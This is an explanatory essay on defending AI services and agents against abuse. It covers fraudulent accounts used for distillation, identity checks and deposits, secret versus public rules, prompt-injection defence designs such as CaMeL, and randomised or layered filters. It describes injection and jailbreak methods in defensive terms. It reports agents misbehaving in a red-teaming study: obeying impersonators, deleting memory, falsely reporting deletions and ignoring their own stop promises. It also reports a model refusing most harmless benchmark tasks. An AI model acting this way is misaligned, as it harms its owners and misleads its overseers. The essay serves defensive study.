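AI companies have trouble keeping out abusers who can easily replace banned accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The companies got access through resellers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

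Operators can change a user's net gain from abuse in several ways. The invented figures below start from the user who gains 10 from abuse and can replace a banned account for 5.

| Change to the rules | Gain *g* | Loss *L* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Identity check raises the cost of a new account to 40 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| User forfeits a deposit of 85 if banned | 10 | 90 | 10% |
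| Rate limit cuts the gain from each account to 1 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Banned user also loses trusted status worth 60 | 10 | 65 | 13% |

An identity check works by making it hard for banned users to return. In 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that an identity document could verify one organisation on OpenAI's platform every 90 days, so a banned user with one document could wait and then return. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation, so a banned user needs another person's document to return. Criminals can get past identity checks, as the Chinese tax fraud showed, but doing so raises their costs.

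Identity checks reduce legitimate users' privacy and sometimes deny them access. OpenAI asks for an original, physical government document from a supported country and may ask for a selfie. Its staff cannot override a failed result, and it does not explain individual decisions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for some uses, but users get several attempts and can fill in a form if they still cannot pass. Anthropic does not accept digital identity cards, so people without a physical one to hand are shut out. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic says it does not train models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worry about what will happen to their data.

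The nearest thing to a deposit at these companies is a minimum purchase. OpenAI's API developers get higher limits as their total purchases grow, and the first paid tier starts at $5, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. This is weaker than a true deposit because customers get a service for their money, and a ban can cost them at most their unspent credit. In 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed required purchases of $5 to $400 for its tiers, but Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* now says that no deposit or purchase will move customers to a higher tier. A deposit large enough to deter a well-funded attacker would also keep out students and small charities.

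Anthropic now relies more on an account's history. The current version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that new organisations may start with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and that the limits rise automatically as they use the service. A banned organisation that opens a new account has to build that history again, and until then the account is less useful for abuse. However, attackers can prepare accounts in advance, and an honest start-up may hit the limit just as its product becomes popular. On the Start tier, for example, use stops once an organisation has spent $500 in a month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit.

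Graduated access combines these measures. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The programme has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but need Red access to get fewer from the stronger Astra. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members who fall short of the security requirements go back to ordinary access. Members therefore have something to lose besides an account. The programme also gives defenders a way to get help openly, so they are less tempted to disguise what they are doing.

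These measures shut out people who qualify in every respect but one. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and it excludes anyone under 18. A technical error at OpenAI also removed some Blue members' access, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back. Trusted routes also attract fraud. Anthropic found that the people behind fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. The argument for all these measures rests mainly on incentives and on cases like this one, and there is little direct measurement of how much abuse they prevent.

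### Rules that work whatever users believe

Spot checks deter users only if users think they are likely enough to be caught. If an operator catches 10% of abuse but users think it catches 2%, someone with *g* = 10 and *L* = 90 will expect to gain 8 and keep abusing the system. To fix this, the operator has to know what users believe, which is harder to observe than what they do.

The economist Robert Wilson argued in the 1980s that game theorists should assume less about what people know of one another to solve practical problems. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris formalized it in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), which studies what a designer can achieve with rules that work whatever people believe about each other.

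Auctions are the standard example. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the best bid depends on what they expect others to bid, so the seller can't predict the result without knowing those expectations. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, people who know what the item is worth to them can do no better than bid that amount, whatever they think their rivals will do. Bergemann and Morris showed that, for an important class of problems, a rule works under all beliefs only if it meets the demanding condition that nobody would want to change their action after learning everything the others knew.

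An operator can apply a looser version of this test by asking whether a safeguard would still work if users knew exactly how it operated. A monthly cap on use passes because it limits users equally whether they think checks are rare or common. A low rate of spot checks fails if it relies on a fearsome reputation to deter users. This is a reason to prefer caps and up-front costs where they are available, and to announce the rate of checking where they aren't. However, an operator that knew its users' beliefs could sometimes do better with a rule designed around those beliefs. The operator also still has to estimate *g* and *L*, because a rule that works whatever users believe can still fail if the operator is wrong about what attackers want.

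### Whether to hide the rules

Many operators keep their rules secret because attackers can use a published rule to work out what to target. Secrecy forces attackers to experiment, and operators can sometimes detect them from their failed attempts, as in the Gandalf game.

Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well, but they call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the classifier's decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

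Secrecy can also make the operator's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator that designs its rule for people who know it, then hides it. In the scoring example, the provider set the cut-off at 7 because it expected qualified applicants to raise their scores. Suppose it keeps the cut-off secret, and an applicant with an honest score of 6 guesses that it is 6.5. The applicant raises their score by half a point and is still rejected. Small errors like this matter because people who adapt to a rule do only as much as they think they need to.

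Ghalme and his co-authors call the resulting rise in the error rate the "price of opacity". They show that secrecy must hurt the operator if *E* is more than 2*e*, where *e* is the rule's error rate when it is public and *E* is the share of people who get a different decision because it is secret. The changed decisions can correct mistakes for at most a share *e* of people, so more than *e* must get a new mistake. A rule that is wrong about 5% of people when public will therefore do worse in secret if secrecy changes the decision for more than 10%.

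The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, simulating applicants who tried to learn the hidden rule from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the operator's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few results, and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With few results to learn from, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have accepted, so secrecy would hurt people with few contacts most. Secrecy sometimes helps the operator. An operator that can predict how people will misjudge its rule can allow for their mistakes, but operators usually lack the information to predict this.

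This result applies more to some AI rules than to others. People applying for trusted access resemble loan applicants, since qualified people need to know what to show, and hiding the criteria will turn some of them away. Most chatbot users never adapt to the safety classifier, so hiding its exact threshold hardly affects them until it wrongly blocks them, while an attacker has to make repeated attempts to find it. It therefore makes sense to publish the conditions for access, the kinds of request the system will refuse and the way to appeal, and to keep thresholds and the choice of sessions to check private. Kerckhoffs' principle implies that the private part should be easy to change. Hiding the existence of a safeguard is harder to defend, and Anthropic has reversed its position on hidden safeguards.

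### How well the theory fits AI systems

Strategic classification assumes that the operator knows what it costs people to change their behaviour. Moderate errors may be tolerable. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of spammers' costs were well off and only a little gaming took place. But finding a good rule can be hard even when the costs are known. Their method efficiently finds a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, such as when swapping one collection of books for another costs the difference in price. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, there isn't even an efficient general method for finding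 a rule that no small adjustment would improve. Nobody has a simple formula for the cost of rewording a request to a chatbot, so operators can use the theory to compare a few candidate rules but can't count on it to find the best one.

The cost of gaming a rule can also fall sharply after the operator has measured it. An expert may need weeks to find a jailbreak that anyone can then copy in seconds. If someone published a trick that cut the cost of faking a point from 0.5 to 0.05, applicants in the scoring example could fake 20 points, and no cut-off on a ten-point scale would keep the unqualified out. Milli and colleagues mention a milder case, in which self-published romance authors used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that operators raise a cut-off gradually as such knowledge spreads. This spares honest users some of the burden early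 on but is too slow for a trick that reaches thousands of people overnight.

The standard model also treats users as many small agents who act separately. Ride-share drivers have broken this assumption by logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses this example in arguing that whichever side updates more often ends up responding to the other. A reseller with 20,000 accounts is a single large agent, and it can treat each ban as a small business expense. But having many accounts can increase its risk if the operator can link them. If each of 200 accounts has an independent 1% chance of detection, the operator has an 87% chance of catching at least one, and if one discovery exposes the rest, the reseller could lose them all. Anthropic linked some of the accounts in its case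 through shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

A published jailbreak is harder to deter, because the person who finds it may not be the one who profits. Suppose a jailbreak takes $500 worth of effort to find and is worth $10 to each of 1,000 people. None of them would look for it for their own use, so an operator that compares each user's effort with their gain will conclude that it is safe. But if a hobbyist who enjoys the search finds the jailbreak and posts it, all 1,000 can use it without the effort of finding it. Penalties can still discourage people who copy it, if the operator can detect them and a ban would hurt them. Penalties are unlikely to stop the hobbyist, who may work on a freely downloadable model where nobody can impose a ban. The operator can do more by reducing what any one jailbreak achieves and how widely it works.

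## Limiting what a successful manipulation can do

Some attackers will get past any deterrent, so an operator should decide in advance how much a successful attacker can do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes this as current best practice for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Nobody yet knows how to secure an agent completely once it reads material from strangers. Models also misbehave when nobody is attacking them, so the same limits protect against accidents.

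The ordinary software around the model should enforce the most important limits. A language model cannot send an email by itself. It writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and a conventional program carries out the request or refuses it. If that program only delivers mail to addresses inside the company, an attacker who has completely fooled the model still can't email anyone outside it. Putting the same rule in the model's instructions is much weaker, because other text that the model reads can override it. Narrowing the model's task also makes the model harder to fool, as the Gandalf experiment showed, but a limit enforced by the software still holds after the model has been fooled.

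### An assistant that reads and sends email

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of an assistant that works through a person's inbox and replies on their behalf. The user has nothing to gain from attacking the assistant, so the danger comes from people who email the user. The operator starts with three lists.

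- It reads the user's requests, incoming email with its attachments, and calendar invitations. Anyone who knows the user's address can write the email and the invitations.
- It can reach the whole mail archive, the contacts and the calendar, which may include unannounced plans or salary details.
- It can change things by sending messages in the user's name and by moving or deleting mail.

To steal information, an attacker needs a planted message, private data that the assistant can reach, and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. To make the assistant delete an important message, the attacker needs only a planted message and an assistant with permission to delete, so cutting off the assistant's access to the archive would not help.

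Each removal makes the assistant less useful in a different way. An assistant that ignored mail from strangers would lose much of its purpose, and a trusted colleague could still forward a planted instruction. An assistant that sees only the current conversation has little to leak in a reply, but it can't use last month's mail to answer a question. An assistant that writes drafts for the user to send keeps most of its value, but it can no longer work unattended. The program that displays the drafts must also block links and remote images that would carry data out. The operator can also vary permissions by task, such as by switching off the send tool while the assistant summarises strangers' mail.

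Alternatively, the operator can leave all three in place and have the user confirm every consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting actions that look safe, such as writing to a coworker, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask that coworker to ignore a security alert. Reviewing a message is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice interface. Tired users approve actions they shouldn't, and even careful users cannot see data hidden in non-printing characters.

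### Separating the plan from the reading

The remaining option is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this to different degrees. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
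|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | At most, set off an action that is already on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
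| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Distort the first step, such as a database query |

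Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient or a second message, but it can change the email's content. This matters more when the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, because a planted instruction might get the assistant to include private information in the reply. Plan-then-execute therefore works best together with a limit on what the assistant can access.

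In the dual-LLM design, the planning model can use a result without seeing it. For example, the reading model finds an address in an email, and conventional software stores the address under a label. The planning model then directs the software to send a message to the address under that label. The planning model never reads the email, so it cannot follow instructions in it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under these designs, because its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. A programming agent loses more because, in their safest version, it receives only a rigid description of outside code, with no explanations or examples. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current kinds of language model, and recommend building agents for particular applications.

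### How CaMeL checks each action

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops the code-then-execute design into a system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to email Priya the delivery date from a supplier's latest message.

1. The planning model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the message. It writes a short Python program that fetches the message, extracts the date and emails it to Priya.
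2. A reading model with no tools extracts the date.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and follows it through every later step.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks a policy.

If the supplier's message contains a hidden request to forward a contract elsewhere, the program has no step that would do so. *SPA* (2026) adds that each piece of data carries a record of who may receive it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a policy that uses these records to permit a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. If the data in the email to Priya came from a payroll file that she may not read, the policy blocks the email.

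*Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed 42% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46%, compared with 83% and 87% without a defence. None of the 909 attacks on either model succeeded with CaMeL in place. Without it, 34% succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against Sonnet 4.5, so for Sonnet 4.5 the benchmark shows many fewer completed tasks and no security benefit. However, on a newer benchmark with less familiar attacks, 13% succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 without CaMeL and none succeeded with it.

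CaMeL's policy checks cause many of the lost tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching the checks on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with the checks off on 112 industrial tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at writing a plan for data they haven't seen.

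CaMeL does worst when the user leaves decisions to the message, as in "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". The newer benchmark in *Trident* consists almost entirely of such requests, and CaMeL completed only 7% to 9% of them. In nearly half of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, the policy blocked an action because it depended on untrusted data, even though the action contained nothing from an attacker. The researchers designed this benchmark to test what their own system does well, so it is weak evidence of how often people make such requests.

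### What CaMeL cannot prevent

CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of the data they carry. A supplier can still give a false delivery date, and Priya will receive it. Planted text can also influence which of the plan's existing branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer. If a program pays an invoice whenever the reading model classifies it as valid, an attacker only has to make the invoice look valid.

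*SPA* points out that the guarantees also depend on people writing a correct policy for each tool, and that a gap in one policy is a gap in the system. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and describe ways secrets could still leak. For example, an observer may learn something when the program does not take an action. They built an alternative with machine-checked security proofs, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both cases, the agent's plan had explicitly marked untrusted data as trustworthy, which the design allows.

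Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one agent pass work to others, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent could include outside text in its instructions to a second agent, which then treated the whole message as its user's request. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and every attack that still succeeded used this route. When the researchers made agents pass outside data through a separate channel, none of the 949 attempts per model succeeded.

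CaMeL also does nothing about users who misuse their own assistant. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it defends against prompt injection but not jailbreaks.

According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some later systems look for ways to finish a task after a restriction blocks it. The system in *Trident* does this by letting the planning model ask questions about untrusted text, provided each question has a fixed set of answers. The model might ask whether an email contains an invoice (two possible answers) and which of three approved suppliers sent it. An attacker who controls both answers can produce only 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, none of which can contain a new bank account number. More generally, an answer with *k* possible values carries log₂ *k* bits, and an attacker who controls *B* bits in total can steer the agent into at most 2^*B* courses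 of action.

The researchers proved this limit, but it is loose in practice. A typical run on their benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 for signals that a step had succeeded or failed. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. The researchers acknowledge that they set the bit limits too high to take effect, so their good results came from the policies, user approval and hiding the text. Their system completed 54% of attacked tasks with GPT-4.1 and 64% with Sonnet 4.5, while CaMeL completed about 10% and 9%.

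Much then depends on how the user responds to approval requests. The system asked for approval about once per task, and between 6% and 9% of the requests were for actions the attacker wanted. No attack on this benchmark succeeded if the user rejected all of these, but 3% to 5% succeeded if the user approved everything. Someone who has approved a dozen legitimate requests in a row may not look closely at the next one.

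### Why a password is easier to filter than a harmful answer

Where a limit is placed also matters for a chatbot that only answers questions. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secret codes in the instructions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off its built-in safety filters. They built an automated attacker that sent ten prompts per round and developed the most successful ones further. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

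The five defences that relied on a model's judgement leaked only part of what they were protecting in the first 25 rounds, but all five eventually leaked most or all of it. Screening the user's input, partly with a second model, failed in round 39, and written security rules failed in round 49. Marking the user's text as data held until round 84, ranking the operator's instructions above the user's held until round 247, and repeating the security rules before and after the main instructions held until round 277. Combining these defences worked better, leaking fragments of the instructions 23 times in 5,000 attacks but never a secret code.

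A filter in ordinary code did best. It blocked any answer that contained text from the instructions, and the researchers recorded no leaks in what they give as 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact matches. As the researchers acknowledge, both would have missed a code that the model spelled out letter by letter or translated into another form. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker could not get the filter to stop applying its rule, but it doesn't show that every secret stayed hidden. The researchers also don't report how many legitimate answers the filter blocked. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend its product.

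Still, exact matching works much better for secrets than for most other harms. The operator knows the code, so a filter can compare every answer with it and doesn't need to recognise the practically unlimited ways of asking for it. Disguised versions of the code are harder to catch, but the operator can avoid the problem by keeping the code out of the model's instructions. Deep and colleagues recommend leaving it in a separate service that the model can call but not read.

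Nobody can write a similar list for dangerous advice. Instructions for making a poison can appear in any wording or language, and an attacker can collect them through several questions that each look harmless. The same sentence may help a poisoner or a hospital pharmacist. A program that judges such answers has to interpret their meaning, which again requires a learned classifier that can make mistakes.

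Code can limit anything it can check against a fixed rule, such as a recipient's address, a payment amount, a folder or the number of messages sent in an hour. When a harm is too open-ended to define by rule, an operator should look for an action that the harm requires and that code can check. For example, a program that cannot reliably recognise a fraudulent invoice can still refuse to pay an account that isn't on file. When the AI's answer itself does the harm, there is no such action to restrict, so permissions help very little.

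### Live agents with few limits

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) shows what can happen without such rules. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to exploit six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. The agents used the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says that strangers should not have direct access to an agent. The researchers looked for possible failures and did not estimate how common they are.

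Checking who was asking would have stopped several of the worst failures. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it. A researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. Discord gives each account a permanent number, so a program could have compared that number with the owner's before allowing any of this.

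Other failures called for limits on what the agents could do or use. One agent wiped its email setup at a stranger's request to protect a secret, but the email containing the secret remained on the mail provider's server. A rule that only the owner can reset an account would have prevented this. Two agents kept a conversation going for about an hour, and some agents started background tasks with no end point, which a time limit would have stopped. Ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server, so it needed a storage quota.

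Permissions would have helped only partly in some cases. A researcher persuaded one agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. The agent removed people from the server because it was following the document. A permission rule could have blocked the removals but could not have made the agent recognise the document as a trick. The same agent later sent a defamatory message to its contacts. A cap on recipients would have reduced the harm but could not have distinguished defamation from a genuine warning.

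Some failures had little to do with permissions. The agents reported deleting information that was still there, and one said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding but kept replying. An operator can catch false reports by having a program check what changed, but this does not make the agent's other statements reliable.

The agents also resisted some attacks on their own. One refused to edit stored emails directly, even though its setup gave it the access to do so. The refusal was correct, but the operator could have removed that access instead of relying on the agent to refuse.

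### Lost functions and ageing limits

The scoring formula for weighing security against usefulness gives a rough idea of when strict separation is worthwhile. If *Q* is the share of AgentDojo attacks that failed and *R* is the share of tasks completed, the GPT-4.1 results in *Trident* give CaMeL a higher score than no defence when the weight on usefulness is below about 0.46. For Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every attack in that benchmark unaided, CaMeL scores lower than no defence at any weight above zero. The comparison probably favours the undefended models, since the benchmark's attacks are well known and a determined attacker would try others.

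An operator can restrict some tasks more than others. An agent that summarises public web pages needs few restrictions if it has no private data and cannot send anything. For an agent that pays invoices, it is reasonable to have a rule that blocks some legitimate payments and sends them to a person. Relying on a model's own caution can also block legitimate work. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it refused 52 of the 97 tasks although they contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks, so it may refuse less in ordinary use.

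Permissions should also stay effective longer than learned filters. A learned filter reflects the attacks in its training data, so when attackers change their wording, its developers have to collect new attacks and retrain it, as OpenAI has done repeatedly to harden its Atlas browser agent. A rule that payments go only to accounts on file doesn't depend on wording, so it still applies when attackers find a new way to fool the model. This argument rests on how the two kinds of safeguard work rather than on a long-term comparison. If the results of Peters-Gill and colleagues hold more widely, strict separation will also reduce usefulness less as models improve.

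Permissions become outdated when the system around them changes. A developer may add a tool that no policy covers, or connect the agent to a second agent that treats its messages as trusted. If customers gain edit access to a folder that only staff could edit, its contents will still count as trusted until someone changes the setting. Operators should therefore redo the lists of what an agent reads, reaches and changes whenever they add a tool, a data source or another agent.

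## Varying the system's behaviour

Permissions limit how much damage a successful attack can do. An operator can also limit how widely the same attack works by varying the system's behaviour across accounts, requests or time. The operator can pick at random which check to run, combine several models or filters so that an attack has to get past all of them, or change the checks over time so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date. Random choice is useful when running every check is impractical. Combining models or filters helps only if they fail on different inputs, and changing the checks helps only if attackers need time to catch up.

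### Why a random check can beat a fixed one

Suppose an operator can run only one of two checks on each request. One catches type A attacks, which do 2 units of harm if they get through, and the other catches type B attacks, which do 1. If the operator always checks for A, attackers use B and each attack does 1 unit of harm. If it always checks for B, attackers use A and each attack does 2. Any fixed choice therefore allows at least 1 unit of harm per attack.

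Now suppose the operator checks for A with probability *q*, with a fresh draw for each request. An attack of type A costs it 2(1 − *q*) on average, and an attack of type B costs it *q*. Attackers will choose whichever does more damage, so the operator does best when the two are equal:

2(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 2/3.

The expected loss is then 2/3 whichever attack they choose. Game theorists call a random rule like this a mixed strategy.

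If the operator picks each check with equal probability (*q* = 1/2), an attack of type A causes an average loss of 1, which is no better than always checking for A. The operator therefore has to weight the draw by how much harm each attack does. It can publish *q*, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle, because only the result of each draw has to stay secret. An operator that could run both checks on every request would lose nothing, so randomness is useful only when resources are too limited for that.

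### Random patrols at an airport and a port

Security agencies have used this reasoning in what researchers call security games. A defender with too few patrols to cover every target commits to a random schedule, and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks a target. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a system that began scheduling road checkpoints and dog patrols at the airport in August 2007. Before then, police kept one checkpoint in place all day and moved it in a fixed sequence from day to day, so an observer could predict its location.

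*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on ARMOR. In the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams on a schedule that treated all terminals alike. This result relies on experts' estimates of what attackers want. The researchers also paid volunteers to play a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every version, whether or not the players could see how the pirates guarded the treasure.

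The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Seven stops at checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms, but Taylor and colleagues call this record "not conclusive". Police can't responsibly switch the system off for comparison, and nobody can count the attacks it deterred. A larger budget also allowed police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, so any improvement may not have come from the randomness.

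An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) describe PROTECT, a similar system that the US Coast Guard began using in the Port of Boston in April 2011. PROTECT assumes that attackers usually, but not always, choose the best target. In simulations, this assumption made its schedules less sensitive to errors in carrying out patrols. Before PROTECT, patrols dipped on one day of the week and peaked on another. Afterwards the dip disappeared, and crews visited the most valuable areas consistently. The Coast Guard also says that PROTECT removed the patterns. A team of mock attackers judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent, and crews who had documented no illicit activity before began to report it without any extra resources. However, the crews also received better guidance on how to patrol, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to both the new schedules and the guidance.

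An attacker at an airport or port may get only one attempt and risks arrest, whereas someone who attacks a chatbot usually loses nothing when it refuses and can try again within seconds.

### How free retries defeat a random defence

In the example with two checks, an attack of type A gets through one time in three. If the attacker can try twice, with a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one success rises to 5/9 and the operator's expected loss to 1.11. This is worse than always checking for A, which limits the loss to 1. No choice of weights brings the loss below 1, because an attacker who tries A and switches to B if blocked causes an average loss of 2(1 − *q*) + *q*², which equals 1 + (1 − *q*)². With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds with A and the operator loses the full 2.

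An attacker can sometimes beat a randomised defence by repeating the same attempt until it works. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Suppose a randomised image classifier labels a manipulated picture correctly 90% of the time. If an attacker submits the picture 20 times, the classifier has a 12% chance of labelling it correctly every time. A classifier that makes its random choices once and then keeps them will label the picture the same way each time, so resubmitting it gains the attacker nothing.

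Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness made three published defences any stronger. Each defence adds random noise to a picture before classifying it. The researchers made versions that used the same noise every time, and attacked both the random and the fixed versions with full knowledge of how they worked. For two of the defences, fixing the noise made little or no difference. The third, DiffPure, classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. With two alternating patterns it reached 83%, and with three it matched the random version. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of the defences, such as averaging over many noisy copies of a picture, although DiffPure benefited from some variety in the noise.

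Randomness also makes a defence harder to evaluate, because a tester whose attack fails can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the draw was unlucky. This may help explain why earlier work was more optimistic. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reported that randomness made spam filters and intrusion detectors harder to evade. But *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) found that although a randomised defender misled a naive attacker, an attacker who sent each probe several times and discarded those with inconsistent answers did 16.7% better on the paper's measure of attack success.

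Lucas and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their numbers may not carry over to language models. Their reasoning does carry over wherever attempts are easy to make and carry no risk, as they assume, but an operator can change those conditions.

### Fixing the draw and making failure costly

The operator can randomly choose a check once per account instead of once per request, for example by calculating the choice from the account number and a secret key. Someone who repeats an attack from that account then gets the same result.

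This is not enough by itself. In the example, an attacker can try A and, if the system blocks it, switch to B. The operator then loses 2 on the third of accounts that it checks for B and 1 on the rest. The average loss is 1.33, which is more than the 1 it would lose by checking every account for A. The operator therefore also needs to penalise failed attempts. If it closes an account after the first blocked attack, the attacker again has one attempt per account, and the expected loss per account returns to 2/3. If attackers also gain exactly what the operator loses, both types of attack leave them worse off on average when losing an account sets them back by more than 2.

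Closing an account at the first flag would be too harsh, because attackers are rare and many flags are wrong. The operator can instead allow a few flags, as in the Gandalf study, or slow down an account that collects them. Either approach limits an attacker's retries without cutting off a legitimate user over a single flag.

Fixing the draw per account also limits how far an attack can spread, provided the versions have different weaknesses. If an operator has ten versions of a safeguard and a published jailbreak beats only one, it will work on about a tenth of accounts, and retrying won't make it work on the rest. Someone with ten accounts has a 65% chance of holding at least one vulnerable account, and the reseller in Anthropic's case, with more than 20,000, would have thousands. An attacker with enough accounts will find the weakest version, so the operator should test each one separately.

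### Filters that fail on the same attacks

If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks will get past all three. But suppose the filters share a blind spot that covers 5% of attacks, and each also misses another 5% independently. Two filters together will then miss about 5.3%, and three about 5.0%. Adding more filters with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 5%. Once attackers find the blind spot, they have no reason to use anything else, so every attack gets through.

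Adding filters can also block more legitimate requests. Three filters that each wrongly block a different 1% of legitimate requests block 3% between them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, that defences which call extra models can multiply the cost of answering a request and slow the answer down.

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs, which is called multi-version or N-version programming. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from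 radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Several, for example, overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line.

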